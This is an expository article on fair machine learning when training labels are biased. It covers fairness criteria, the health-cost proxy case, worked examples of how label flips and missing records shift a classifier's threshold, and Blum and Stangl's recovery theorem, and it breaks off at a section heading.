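# Fair machine learning with unreliable labels: why maximising accuracy under fairness constraints can fail

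## The standard fair-learning problem and how its labels fail

Fair machine learning is a branch of computer science and statistics that studies how automated predictions treat different groups of people. Banks use such predictions to decide on loans, employers to sort applications, and courts to judge whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Ferrara (2026) recounts in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that, for the first decades of the digital age, developers judged a system by a single number, such as its accuracy, and assumed that a system built to raise that number was neutral. The field grew out of the realisation that a system can be accurate on average and still repeatedly turn down people from one group when it should not.

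The usual remedy is to pick the most accurate prediction rule among those that treat the groups equally in some stated sense. The developer needs a record of the right answers to count a rule's errors and, for most meanings of "equally", to check whether the rule treats the groups equally. Much of the criticism of this approach is that the record may be wrong or incomplete, and more so for one group than for another.

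### Labels, scores and classifiers

The features, x, are what the decision-maker knows about a person beforehand, such as income or past loans. Each person belongs to either the advantaged group, A, or the disadvantaged group, B, as in *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019). The true label, Y, is the outcome or quality the decision-maker wants to predict. For example, Y = 1 might mean that an applicant can repay a loan, and Y = 0 that the applicant cannot. The observed label, Ỹ, is the value recorded in the data in place of Y.

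A classifier is a rule h that takes a person's features and group and returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). Its true accuracy is the share of people for whom h = Y, and its observed accuracy is the share for whom h = Ỹ. Only the observed accuracy can be computed from the data.

A person's score, s, is the probability that their true label is positive, given their features and group. If 100 applicants have identical files and 80 of them would repay, each has a score of 0.8. No rule that uses only the file can separate the 80 from the 20, so the most accurate rule accepts everyone and is right 80 times. More generally, accepting a person with score s is right with probability s, and rejecting that person is right with probability 1 − s. Accepting people whose score is at least 1/2 and rejecting the rest therefore gives the highest possible true accuracy. This rule is the Bayes-optimal classifier,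 and it makes only the mistakes that the features leave unavoidable. The average score in a group is the group's base rate, the share of its members whose true label is positive.

In practice nobody knows the scores, so the standard approach is empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing, from a family of candidate classifiers, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on past cases. With enough cases and a rich enough family, the chosen classifier comes close to the Bayes-optimal one, provided that the recorded labels are true and the past cases resemble the population.

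### Three meanings of equal treatment

Demographic parity requires that both groups have the same acceptance rate:

P(h = 1 | A) = P(h = 1 | B)

Under demographic parity, a bank that approves 30 of every 100 applicants from group A must approve 30 of every 100 from group B. This criterion doesn't use labels, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to it partly for that reason. A bank could satisfy it by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. And if the groups have different base rates, even a perfect predictor violates the criterion.

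Their alternative, equal opportunity, compares only people whose label is positive:

P(h = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(h = 1 | Y = 1, B)

Equal opportunity requires the true positive rate to be the same in both groups. If 90 of every 100 people in group A who would repay get a loan, then 90 of every 100 such people in group B must get one too. The criterion does not restrict how lenders treat people who would default.

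Equalized odds covers them too, by requiring equal false positive rates as well:

P(h = 1 | Y = y, A) = P(h = 1 | Y = y, B), for y = 1 and y = 0

If the bank lends to 10 of every 100 defaulters in group A, it must lend to 10 of every 100 defaulters in group B.

A perfect predictor, h = Y, satisfies both of these label-based criteria whatever the base rates, which Hardt and colleagues consider a main advantage. They assume that Y is the actual outcome and that the developer has data on it. A developer who has only Ỹ will use Ỹ in the formula instead. Someone who would have repaid but is recorded as a defaulter is then excluded from the set of people for whom equal opportunity requires equal rates.

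### The constrained problem

Put together, the goal and the condition form what the following sections call the constrained problem. With equal opportunity as the condition, it reads:

maximise P(h = Ỹ) over the classifiers h in the family,
subject to P(h = 1 | Ỹ = 1, A) = P(h = 1 | Ỹ = 1, B)

Either of the other criteria can replace the second line. There are several ways to solve such a problem. Hardt and colleagues leave the training unchanged and adjust the model's predictions afterwards. If those predictions are yes or no, the adjustment requires choosing four values, the probabilities of a final yes for each combination of original prediction and group. Finding the best four values is a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves easily.

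Suppose first that the labels are correct, so that Ỹ = Y. A fairness constraint, like any other constraint, then cannot raise the highest achievable accuracy, because every classifier that satisfies it was already available without it. The highest achievable accuracy stays the same if at least one of the most accurate classifiers satisfies the constraint, and falls otherwise.

The loss of accuracy depends on the fairness criterion. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 60 in A and 40 in B are qualified, and the features are good enough to identify every qualified applicant. An unconstrained classifier gets all 200 people right. Demographic parity requires it to accept the same number, k, from each group. For any k between 40 and 60, it rejects 60 − k qualified applicants from A and accepts k − 40 unqualified ones from B, for a total of 20 errors, so accuracy falls to 90%.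 Equal opportunity and equalized odds would not reduce accuracy here, since the perfect classifier satisfies both.

This reasoning underlies the common claim that fairness constraints reduce accuracy. It holds only for the distribution on which the developer measures accuracy. (On a small sample, a constraint may also help by reducing noise in the estimate, but that benefit fades as the data grow.) If Ỹ and Y differ, a constraint cannot raise observed accuracy but may still raise true accuracy. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) make this point in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, in response to critics of fairness constraints on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Those critics count errors against rearrest records, and if the records are racially biased, the error count is a poor measure of how much the constraints reduce accuracy.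 Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also acknowledge that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, as opposed to who gets arrested. That weakens the case for a large loss of accuracy, but it also makes the true effect hard to work out from the same records.

### Wrong, missing and selective labels

Label bias here means label errors whose rate differs between groups. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) uses the term more broadly, for any outcome observed with measurement error. In Blum and Stangl's model, each true positive in group B has a fixed chance ν, the flip rate, of being recorded as a negative, and all other labels are correct. They have in mind something like a résumé-scoring system trained on a prejudiced hiring manager's past scores. Errors can also run in both directions, in which case there are two rates, ν⁺ for positives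 recorded as negative and ν⁻ for negatives recorded as positive.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, when labels have systematic errors of this sort, an extra feature can improve predictions of the recorded outcome while worsening predictions of the true one. This happens in particular when, with the other features held fixed, the added feature rises with one outcome and falls with the other. If the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by additive, independent noise, the usual rule that more information improves predictions still holds.

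Under-representation bias removes some records but leaves the labels on the rest correct. In Blum and Stangl's version, each positive example from group B stays in the data with probability β and is otherwise removed entirely. For instance, good candidates from the group might have had other options and never applied. The loss depends on the true label, whereas many writers use "underrepresentation" for a milder problem, in which a group is simply scarce in the data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) studied the milder problem on seven datasets in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They removed members of the disadvantaged group regardless of label, or flipped the group's positive labels, and then tested the trained models on untouched data. Scarcity did less harm than the literature had led them to expect, and label bias did more. The result makes sense, because removing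 people regardless of label doesn't change the proportion of positives among similar people. Removing mainly positives does change that proportion, so the result is little evidence that such removal is also mild.

Selective labels are labels that exist only for people who received a positive decision. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues and illustrates it with his experience consulting for a company that arranged very small loans. The company had repayment data only for loans that its human loan officers had approved. He could check the new system where it was stricter than the officers, but not where it would have lent and they had refused, because those loans were never made. The lender usually still has the refused applicants' records, whereas in Blum and Stangl's model the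 missing records have vanished.

An invented group of 100 people, 60 of them truly positive, illustrates the differences. In the last row, a lender has accepted 50 of the 100 people, and 35 of those 50 repaid.

| | Recorded positive | Recorded negative | No label | Positives among recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Label bias, ν = 1/3 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% |
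| Under-representation bias, β = 1/3 | 20 | 40 | 40, absent from the data | 33% |
| Selective labels | 35 | 15 | 50, refused | 70% |

The first two failures make the group look worse than it is. In this example, selective labels make it look better because the lender chose somewhat better than at random, though it still refused 25 people who would have repaid. Real datasets can have several of these failures at once.

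### Health costs as a label for health needs

The best-documented case of a bad label comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to find those patients. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They had access to the algorithm's inputs, objective and scores, which is unusual for outside researchers. The algorithm did not use race as a feature. It was meant to predict who would need care, but the label its makers chose was the future cost of each patient's care.

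Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score, even though the score looked fair as a predictor of cost. Patients of both races with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs: at the median score, $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. At the 97th percentile of risk, where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. These counts came from recorded diagnoses, which could miss illness in people who see doctors less often, but laboratory values and blood pressure showed the same pattern. At a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure.

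The gap arose because less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 per year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to strained relations between Black patients and the health system. An algorithm that predicted costs well would therefore understate Black patients' needs. The researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%.

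They also trained new models that differed only in the label. The model that predicted total cost was better at finding expensive patients. The 3% of patients it ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for a model that predicted active chronic conditions. But the chronic-conditions model was better at finding sick patients. Its top 3% had 14.8% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5% for the cost model. Black patients made up 26.7% of its top group and 14.1% of the cost model's. A developer who compared the two models on cost alone would have chosen the one that was worse for the programme's stated purpose.

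The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health cut that excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%, without a fairness constraint. This repair depended on having a better measure of health. More recent guidance on health data, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, recommends that people documenting a dataset flag labels at high risk of bias, and uses health-care cost as an example of a proxy label.

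Criminal justice has no such better measure, because tools that aim to predict reoffending learn from arrests, and many offences never lead to one. Earlier research cited by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that the concentration of police in certain areas of Seattle led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did the same. For violent crime, the difference can run the other way. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) found that, among violent incidents known to police in 16 US states, 56% of those with a White offender ended in arrest, compared with 42% of those with a Black offender. This was largely because police forces that dealt with more Black offenders made fewer arrests per offence. A single flip rate for each group would not capture how these differences vary by crime and place.

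## The argument against maximising accuracy on biased labels

The case against solving the constrained problem with biased labels has four premises.

1. The decision-maker wants to predict true labels.
2. Observed labels differ from true labels, and at different rates in different groups.
3. The learner, meaning the training procedure, ranks classifiers by how often they match the observed labels.
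4. A fairness constraint removes some classifiers from the ranking but leaves the order of the rest unchanged.

If all four premises hold, the fair classifier that scores highest on the biased labels may not be the most accurate on the true labels. The drop in accuracy that a developer measures after adding a fairness constraint may also differ from the real loss, and there may be no real loss at all. The argument shows only that these outcomes are possible. Whether they occur depends on the errors in the labels, so it helps to examine how those errors affect a classifier before turning to the objections.

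### How wrong labels move the cut

Take the people in one group who have identical features, and therefore the same score s. A share s of them are true positives, and of these a share 1 − ν⁺ have a positive label in the data. The remaining 1 − s are true negatives, and a share ν⁻ of these have a positive label by mistake. The observed score, the probability that a person's observed label is positive, is the sum of the two parts:

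observed score = (1 − ν⁺)s + ν⁻(1 − s) = ν⁻ + (1 − ν⁺ − ν⁻)s

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) gives this formula with separate error rates for each group. The formula assumes that, within a group, the chance of a label error depends only on the true label, not on the features.

A learner with plenty of data ends up estimating the observed score, and it accepts people for whom that score is at least 1/2. Solving for s gives the true score that a person needs:

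s ≥ (1/2 − ν⁻) / (1 − ν⁺ − ν⁻)

This holds as long as the two error rates sum to less than 1; above 1, the observed score falls as the true score rises. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues prove the same result without reference to groups in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. The most accurate classifier on the noisy data differs from the Bayes-optimal one only in its threshold.

| ν⁺ (positives recorded as negative) | ν⁻ (negatives recorded as positive) | True score needed |
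|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.38 |

If group A's labels are correct and group B has ν⁺ = 0.4 and ν⁻ = 0, the learner accepts someone from A with a 51% chance of repaying and rejects someone from B with an 80% chance. It still ranks the members of B correctly, because the observed score rises with the true one, so the only error is in where the threshold falls.

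### A worked population

An invented population of 400 people, 75% in group A and 25% in group B, illustrates the effect. In each group, half the people have strong files, with a true score of 0.8, and half have weak files, with a true score of 0.2. The labels for A are correct, but half of the true positives in B are labelled negative (ν = 0.5).

| | People | True positives | Recorded positives | True score | Observed score |
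|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong file | 150 | 120 | 120 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A, weak file | 150 | 30 | 30 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B, strong file | 50 | 40 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B, weak file | 50 | 10 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Both of B's observed scores are below 1/2, so a learner without a fairness constraint rejects everyone in B. The Bayes-optimal classifier accepts everyone with a strong file.

| | Matches with observed labels | Observed accuracy | Matches with true labels | True accuracy |
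|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained learner | 315 of 400 | 78.75% | 290 of 400 | 72.5% |
| Bayes-optimal classifier | 305 of 400 | 76.25% | 320 of 400 | 80% |

The two rules disagree only about the 50 people in B with strong files. Accepting them matches 20 observed labels and rejecting them matches 30, so the unconstrained learner rejects them. But 40 of the 50 have a positive true label, so rejecting them matches 30 fewer true labels than accepting them would.

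### Whether the decision-maker wants the true label

Some decision-makers care about the recorded outcome itself. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the example of lending, where a missed payment is the event the lender wants to predict. Property tax is another example, because American assessors try to estimate a home's market value, which *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) measures by the price the home fetches in a sale between strangers. In the hospital case, the cost label would have suited an insurer that wanted to forecast next year's bills.

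The argument doesn't apply to these users, because for them the observed label is the true label. Whether a label is biased therefore depends on its use. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, make this point about a census dataset that records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The label may be a good record of income, but it becomes biased when someone treats it as a measure of skill or of contribution to the economy, since women have historically earned less and done more unpaid work. Inspecting the data alone can't show whether a label is biased in this way.

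The labels in the lending example are also less reliable than they seem. A lender sees defaults only on the loans it made, and some files contain a past lender's judgement instead of a repayment history. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, describe how American lenders labelled qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters and refused them loans. A model trained on those labels would learn to predict the lenders' opinions.

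A decision-maker can want to predict true labels without caring about the disadvantaged group. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) models a firm that selects people by their qualifications under a fairness constraint. If one group's labels are biased, the firm's utility falls under demographic parity and under equal true positive rates, and can rise or fall under equal false positive rates. In the worked example, a lender that rejects everyone in group B with a strong file turns away 40 people who would repay and avoids 10 who would not.

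A harder objection is that there may be no single true label. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that an unknown, unbiased true labelling exists, and that the observed labels came from someone who may be biased but otherwise tries to be accurate. This seems reasonable for illness or repayment, but less so for a "successful student", because people disagree about what success is and, as Li and colleagues note, any measurable stand-in, such as grades, may favour some groups. The formulas above need one definite Y, so a university that can't settle what it wants to predict can't use them to work out how far its labels are off.

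### Whether the errors differ between groups

The second premise is an empirical claim, and it may be false in some settings. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* cites research in which the racial mix of people arrested for violent crimes was consistent with victims' reports and offenders' self-reports. The 16-state data discussed above suggest instead that arrests for violent crime miss more Black offenders than White ones, so this evidence is mixed. Even so, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning".

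The formula for the cut suggests that comparing overall error rates is the wrong test. Suppose that 30% of B's labels are wrong and only 5% of A's, but that within each group positives and negatives are mislabelled at the same rate. The cut is then 1/2 in both groups, so with enough data the learner finds the Bayes-optimal classifier despite the large difference in label quality.

The cut can also move when the labels count as unbiased. Li and colleagues define label bias as a difference between groups in the share of labels that are wrong. For example, two groups, A and B, each have a base rate of 50%. In A, 20% of the negatives are labelled positive, and in B, 20% of the positives are labelled negative. One label in ten is wrong in each group, so there is no label bias by that definition, but the cut falls to 0.38 for A and rises to 0.63 for B.

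The argument therefore depends on label errors being more common in one direction than the other, and on this imbalance being larger in one group. If both groups have ν⁺ = 0.4 and ν⁻ = 0, everyone faces the same cutoff of 0.83. That treats people with equal scores equally, but it still rejects many who are more likely than not to be qualified.

Such lopsided errors are easy to find. Li and colleagues cite a study of pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through the skin, which missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White ones. They also cite evidence that people with more sexist attitudes are less likely to notice gender bias in image search results, which matters if such people label the data. Both are failures to record a true positive. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*,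 varied their assumptions about how arrests differ from offences in two criminal-justice datasets, and found that even small biases in the labels could cast doubt on conclusions about a tool's fairness.

### Whether more data would help

The third premise holds because developers can usually measure only observed accuracy. They measure it on held-out cases, which come from the same source as the training cases and contain the same kinds of label errors, so an ordinary test doesn't reveal the problem.

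In the worked population, a larger sample makes the mistake more likely. Suppose the learner looks at five past applicants from B with strong files and accepts applicants like them if most of the five have positive labels. Each label is positive with probability 0.4, so the learner reaches the right decision by luck about 32% of the time. With 101 past applicants, it does so about 2% of the time.

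Li and colleagues tested this in a more realistic setting, where a developer buys a few labels at a time and chooses which cases to label. They compared five ways of choosing, three of which aimed to reduce differences between groups. For example, "fair active learning" picks cases where the model's prediction is uncertain and where adding the label is expected to make the model fairer. Of the other two, one picked the cases with the most uncertain predictions and the other picked at random.

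Their first experiment used the census data, in which about a third of the men and a tenth of the women earned more than $50,000. The researchers invented a true label by switching the labels of randomly chosen women from negative to positive until both sexes had the same share of positives. They started with ten labelled people and obtained up to 200 labels. Under fair active learning, the model's accuracy on the observed labels was higher for women than for men, and the gap narrowed as they added labels. On the invented true labels, its accuracy was lower for women and the gap widened. A likely reason is that a model can match about nine in ten of the women's observed labels by rejecting nearly all the women.

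The second experiment used 1,471 tweets that people had labelled for offensive language. The researchers treated the majority verdict of workers told to consider the context as the true label, and the verdict of whichever available worker was most biased against tweets in African American English as the observed label. More data again shrank the accuracy gap on the observed labels but widened it on the true labels. In both experiments, choosing the most uncertain cases looked like the fairest of the five strategies on the observed labels but was the least fair on the true labels. Some of the strategies direct new data to whichever group the model seems to serve worse, which would have been men in the first experiment and people who do not write in African American English in the second.

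Li and colleagues designed both experiments to have strong label bias, using invented labels in one and a deliberate worst case in the other. The results show that extra data can backfire, but they are poor evidence of how often it does in practice.

Ceccon and colleagues tested more broadly whether more data from the disadvantaged group helps. When they relabelled 20% of that group's positives as negative, the difference in true positive rates between men and women in the census data rose from 0.08 to 0.21. In six of eight comparisons, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training altogether produced a smaller difference than including it with partly wrong labels. Most of these improvements were small compared with the variation between training runs, so the safer conclusion is that the mislabelled records often added little.

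As Blum and Stangl point out, if the best rule for A is also the best rule for B, a developer can learn it from A's data and ignore B's. In the worked example, the developer would train on the 300 people in A and apply the resulting rule to everyone. This works only if the same file implies the same score in both groups.

Extra features can also mislead. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues imagine two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because heavier policing leads to more arrests per offence. A model that includes the neighbourhood will correctly predict more future arrests for this person, but developers who read the prediction as a forecast of crime will wrongly conclude that this person is more likely to offend. The formula for the cut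 assumes that errors do not depend on features, but here they depend on the neighbourhood. These errors distort the ranking of people, so moving a single cut would not correct them.

Cooper and Abrams have a different objection to gathering more data on disadvantaged groups. Data collection is often a form of surveillance, and these groups already get more of it than others. They suggest asking how much extra surveillance a gain in fairness would justify, and whether a few high-quality features might be enough. This drawback should be weighed, but it doesn't mean that more data never helps. More accurate labels do help, as the model that predicted chronic conditions showed in the hospital case.

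### What a constraint changes

The fourth premise is true by definition, since a constraint only determines which classifiers the learner may choose. But narrowing the choice may be enough to lead the learner back to the Bayes-optimal classifier, as equal opportunity does in the worked population.

That success depends on the population. Suppose B makes up 80% of the people instead of 25%, and everything else stays the same. A rule that rejects everyone now has an observed accuracy of 70%, and a rule that accepts everyone with a strong file has 68%. Both rules satisfy equal opportunity and demographic parity, so neither constraint excludes the worse rule. The learner therefore rejects everyone and has a true accuracy of 50%, although a fair classifier with a true accuracy of 80% was available.

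A constraint that refers to labels is also weak because the developer checks it on the biased data. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the "biased ruler effect". Its experiments use models that mark which pixels of a picture belong to an object. When the researchers raised label corruption from 50% to 75% on a dataset of celebrity photographs, the performance gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% on the observed labels but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% on clean labels. The unconstrained learner in the original worked population shows a similar distortion. Its observed accuracy is 80% for A and 75% for B, a gap that many developers would tolerate, but its true accuracy for B is only 50%.

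### The measured cost of fairness

Replacing the unconstrained rule in the worked population with the Bayes-optimal one raises accuracy on the true labels by 7.5 percentage points. A developer who measured accuracy on the biased labels would see a loss of 2.5 points and might report that fairness had reduced accuracy.

Cooper and Abrams find it inconsistent that researchers cite biased labels as a reason to develop fair methods, then treat the same labels as correct when they count the methods' errors. They quote Wick and colleagues, who called this a "pernicious modeling-evaluating dualism". *Fair Learning with Biased Labels* similarly attributes part of the apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy to a "category error", confusing what people observe with what they want to measure. Cooper and Abrams go further and argue that, if accuracy reflects past unfairness, the trade-off is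 between fairness and unfairness.

That last step seems too strong, because biased labels still contain information. In the worked population, all of A's labels are correct, and B's observed scores rank people correctly. Some of a measured loss in accuracy may also be real. Demographic parity lowered accuracy in the earlier example with 200 applicants, even though every label there was correct.

*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) argues more carefully, tracing the trade-off to data in which positives and negatives are harder to tell apart in the disadvantaged group. It then proves that a fair classifier that looks suboptimal on the recorded data is the most accurate one on some "ideal" distributions for that group. The proof gives no evidence that the actual population resembles any of these distributions, and a developer who assumed that it did could excuse any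 loss of accuracy.

A trade-off can also be absent for reasons unrelated to label bias. Smith and colleagues studied 26 million home sales in 95% of US counties, with the sale price as the label. They counted an assessment as fair if owners of cheap homes didn't pay a larger share of their home's value in tax than owners of expensive ones. When they added property features to simulated assessment models, accuracy usually improved, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. Assessors with little information tend to value every home near the local average, which overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones, so better information improves both accuracy and fairness. A developer who finds no trade-off therefore can't infer that a constraint has corrected biased labels, because the improvement may come from a better model.

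## When a fairness constraint brings back the right classifier

In the worked population, the learner finds the Bayes-optimal classifier under equal opportunity when group B makes up 25% of the people, but not when it makes up 80%. A theorem by Blum and Stangl explains both results. It gives conditions under which the Bayes-optimal classifier solves the constrained problem even though the learner sees only biased data. They call this recovery. It doesn't require the developer to know how many labels are wrong, or which ones.

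### What the theorem assumes

In the model, each group has its own Bayes-optimal classifier, since a strong file may look different in the two groups. Blum and Stangl assume that these classifiers accept the same share, p, of each group, and that the probability that a person's true label disagrees with the classifier's decision is the same, η, for everyone in both groups. People the classifier accepts therefore have a score of 1 − η, people it rejects have a score of η, and both groups have the same base rate. In the worked population, p = 1/2 and η = 0.2, so the scores are 0.8 and 0.2.

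The bias affects only B's data and can combine missing records with flipped labels. Each true positive stays in the data with probability β⁺ and each true negative with probability β⁻. Each remaining positive is then flipped to negative with probability ν. None of these probabilities depends on the features.

Equal base rates are a strong assumption, and Blum and Stangl accept that it may be unrealistic in some settings. They think it is plausible for certain alleged crimes, which different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. They also assume unlimited data.

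Recovery can fail in two ways. The Bayes-optimal classifier may violate the constraint on the biased data, in which case the learner can't choose it. Or it may satisfy the constraint, but another classifier may also satisfy it with fewer observed errors.

### Checking the constraint on biased data

Equal opportunity avoids the first kind of failure because flips remove positives evenly. In the worked population, the Bayes-optimal classifier accepts 40 of B's 50 true positives, a rate of 0.8, and 20 of its 25 recorded positives, which is again 0.8. In general, flips multiply the number of accepted positives and the number of all positives by the same factor, 1 − ν, which cancels:

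observed true positive rate = (1 − ν) × accepted positives / ((1 − ν) × all positives) = true positive rate

The two factors cancel for every classifier, so, as Sharma and Deshpande point out, the same classifiers satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data as on the correct data. This depends on label flips being unrelated to the features. If the people who recorded the labels had missed positives with weak files more often than those with strong files, the two factors would differ.

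Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and the flipped labels distort the rate in B. The mislabelled positives are recorded as negatives, and most of them have strong files. The Bayes-optimal classifier accepts 30 of the 150 recorded negatives in A, a false positive rate of 0.2, and 30 of the 75 in B, a rate of 0.4. Only 10 of those 30 people in B are true negatives, and the true rate is 0.2 in both groups. So the classifier satisfies equalized odds on the true labels but violates it on the observed ones, and the learner has to discard it. Blum and Stangl show that this happens even if the features identify every qualified person. Each mislabelled person in B whom the classifier accepts then counts as a false positive, and it can't reject them without also rejecting correctly labelled people with the same features.

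Demographic parity is robust to label flips alone. It compares acceptance rates, which depend on the features and the classifier, and a flip changes neither. The Bayes-optimal classifier accepts half of each group before and after the flips. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* explains this robustness in the same way. Blum and Stangl conclude that demographic parity is also inadequate, under flips as well as under missing records, but they are mistaken about flips alone.

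Blum and Stangl's counterexample involves under-representation. In it, half of each group is qualified, the features identify every qualified person, and half of B's qualified members are missing from the data. The Bayes-optimal classifier accepts a third of the people in B's records and half of those in A's, so it violates demographic parity.

The following table shows the Bayes-optimal classifier applied to the worked population, first with half of B's positives mislabelled and then with half missing instead.

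| | Group A | B, true labels | B, half of positives flipped | B, half of positives missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| False positive rate | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.4** | 0.2 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.4** |

Equal opportunity can recover the right classifier both when labels are flipped and when positives are missing. Equalized odds fails when labels are flipped, and demographic parity fails when positives are missing. For example, if half the positives are missing, a learner constrained by demographic parity would accept a sixth of B's weak files to raise B's acceptance rate to 0.5.

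The published version of the paper also considers calibration, which here requires the share of positives among accepted people to be the same in both groups, and likewise among rejected people. Blum and Stangl show that, when positives are missing, requiring calibration can make the damage worse than it would be with no constraint. In the table's last column, 67% of the accepted people in B's records are positive, compared with 80% in A's, so the Bayes-optimal classifier fails this test as well.

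In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) also argue that the remedy should match the bias. They compare label bias with selection bias and find situations where minimising a fairness measure does not produce the fairest possible distribution.

### The two inequalities

Passing the check is not enough, because another classifier that passes may have fewer observed errors. Blum and Stangl's main theorem says that the Bayes-optimal classifier has the fewest observed errors among all classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data if

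(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β⁺ − ηβ⁻] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β⁻ − η(1 − 2ν)β⁺] > 0

where r is B's share of the population.

The left side of the first inequality is the net gain in matched observed labels, per person with a strong file, from accepting all strong files instead of rejecting them. In A, accepting such a person is right with probability 1 − η and wrong with probability η, so the net gain is 1 − 2η. In B, flips and missing records change the balance of positive and negative labels, and the square bracket gives the result. The second inequality makes the same comparison for rejecting all weak files instead of accepting them.

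In the worked population no records are missing, so β⁺ and β⁻ are both 1. The first expression is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × (0 − 0.2) = 0.40 and the second is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.65. With 200 strong files and 200 weak ones, these amount to 80 and 130 labels, which matches a direct count.

| | Observed labels matched | True positive rate in A | Observed true positive rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|
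| Accept strong files in A only | 315 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Accept strong files in both groups | 305 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reject everyone | 225 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept everyone | 175 | 1 | 1 |

Equal opportunity excludes the rule in the first row, so the learner moves to the one in the second row, which is the Bayes-optimal classifier. This switch appears to lower accuracy by 2.5 points but actually raises it by 7.5.

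The constraint works because the learner cannot reject B's strong files without also rejecting A's. Rejecting B's would match 10 more observed labels, but rejecting A's would match 90 fewer. This is why recovery is easier when B is small. If B makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3, both inequalities hold for any flip rate below 1 and any loss of records short of total loss. The same is true if B makes up at most a third and η is below 1/4.

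Blum and Stangl prove the theorem by starting from any pair of classifiers, one for each group, that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data, and then improving it. Suppose the pair accepts some weak files in B and rejects some strong ones. In the worked population, four people in B with weak files have, on average, as many recorded positives among them as one person with a strong file (4 × 0.1 = 0.4). Rejecting those four people and accepting the one with the strong file leaves the true positive rate unchanged and avoids three observed errors on average. A similar trade works in A.

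When no more trades are possible, each classifier departs from the Bayes-optimal one in at most one direction, either by rejecting some strong files or by accepting some weak ones. Equal opportunity then forces the departure to have the same direction and size in both groups. The number of observed errors changes linearly with the size of the departure, so the minimum lies at one of three extremes: no departure, rejecting everyone, or accepting everyone. The two inequalities hold when making no departure produces fewer observed errors than either of the other two options. If either inequality fails, the learner rejects or accepts everyone.

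The guarantee holds for any flip rate below 1, but it is less useful when data are limited. If 99% of B's positives had the wrong label, the population in the worked example would contain, on average, half a recorded positive in B from which to estimate a true positive rate. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, studied finite samples by injecting bias into synthetic training data and testing the models on untouched data. They looked at under-representation with equalized odds as the constraint, a combination for which Blum and Stangl also prove recovery. Even simple models needed a lot of data for this recovery. With smaller datasets and little to moderate bias, the constrained model was no closer to the Bayes-optimal classifier than an unconstrained one.

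### Why the repair is usually partial

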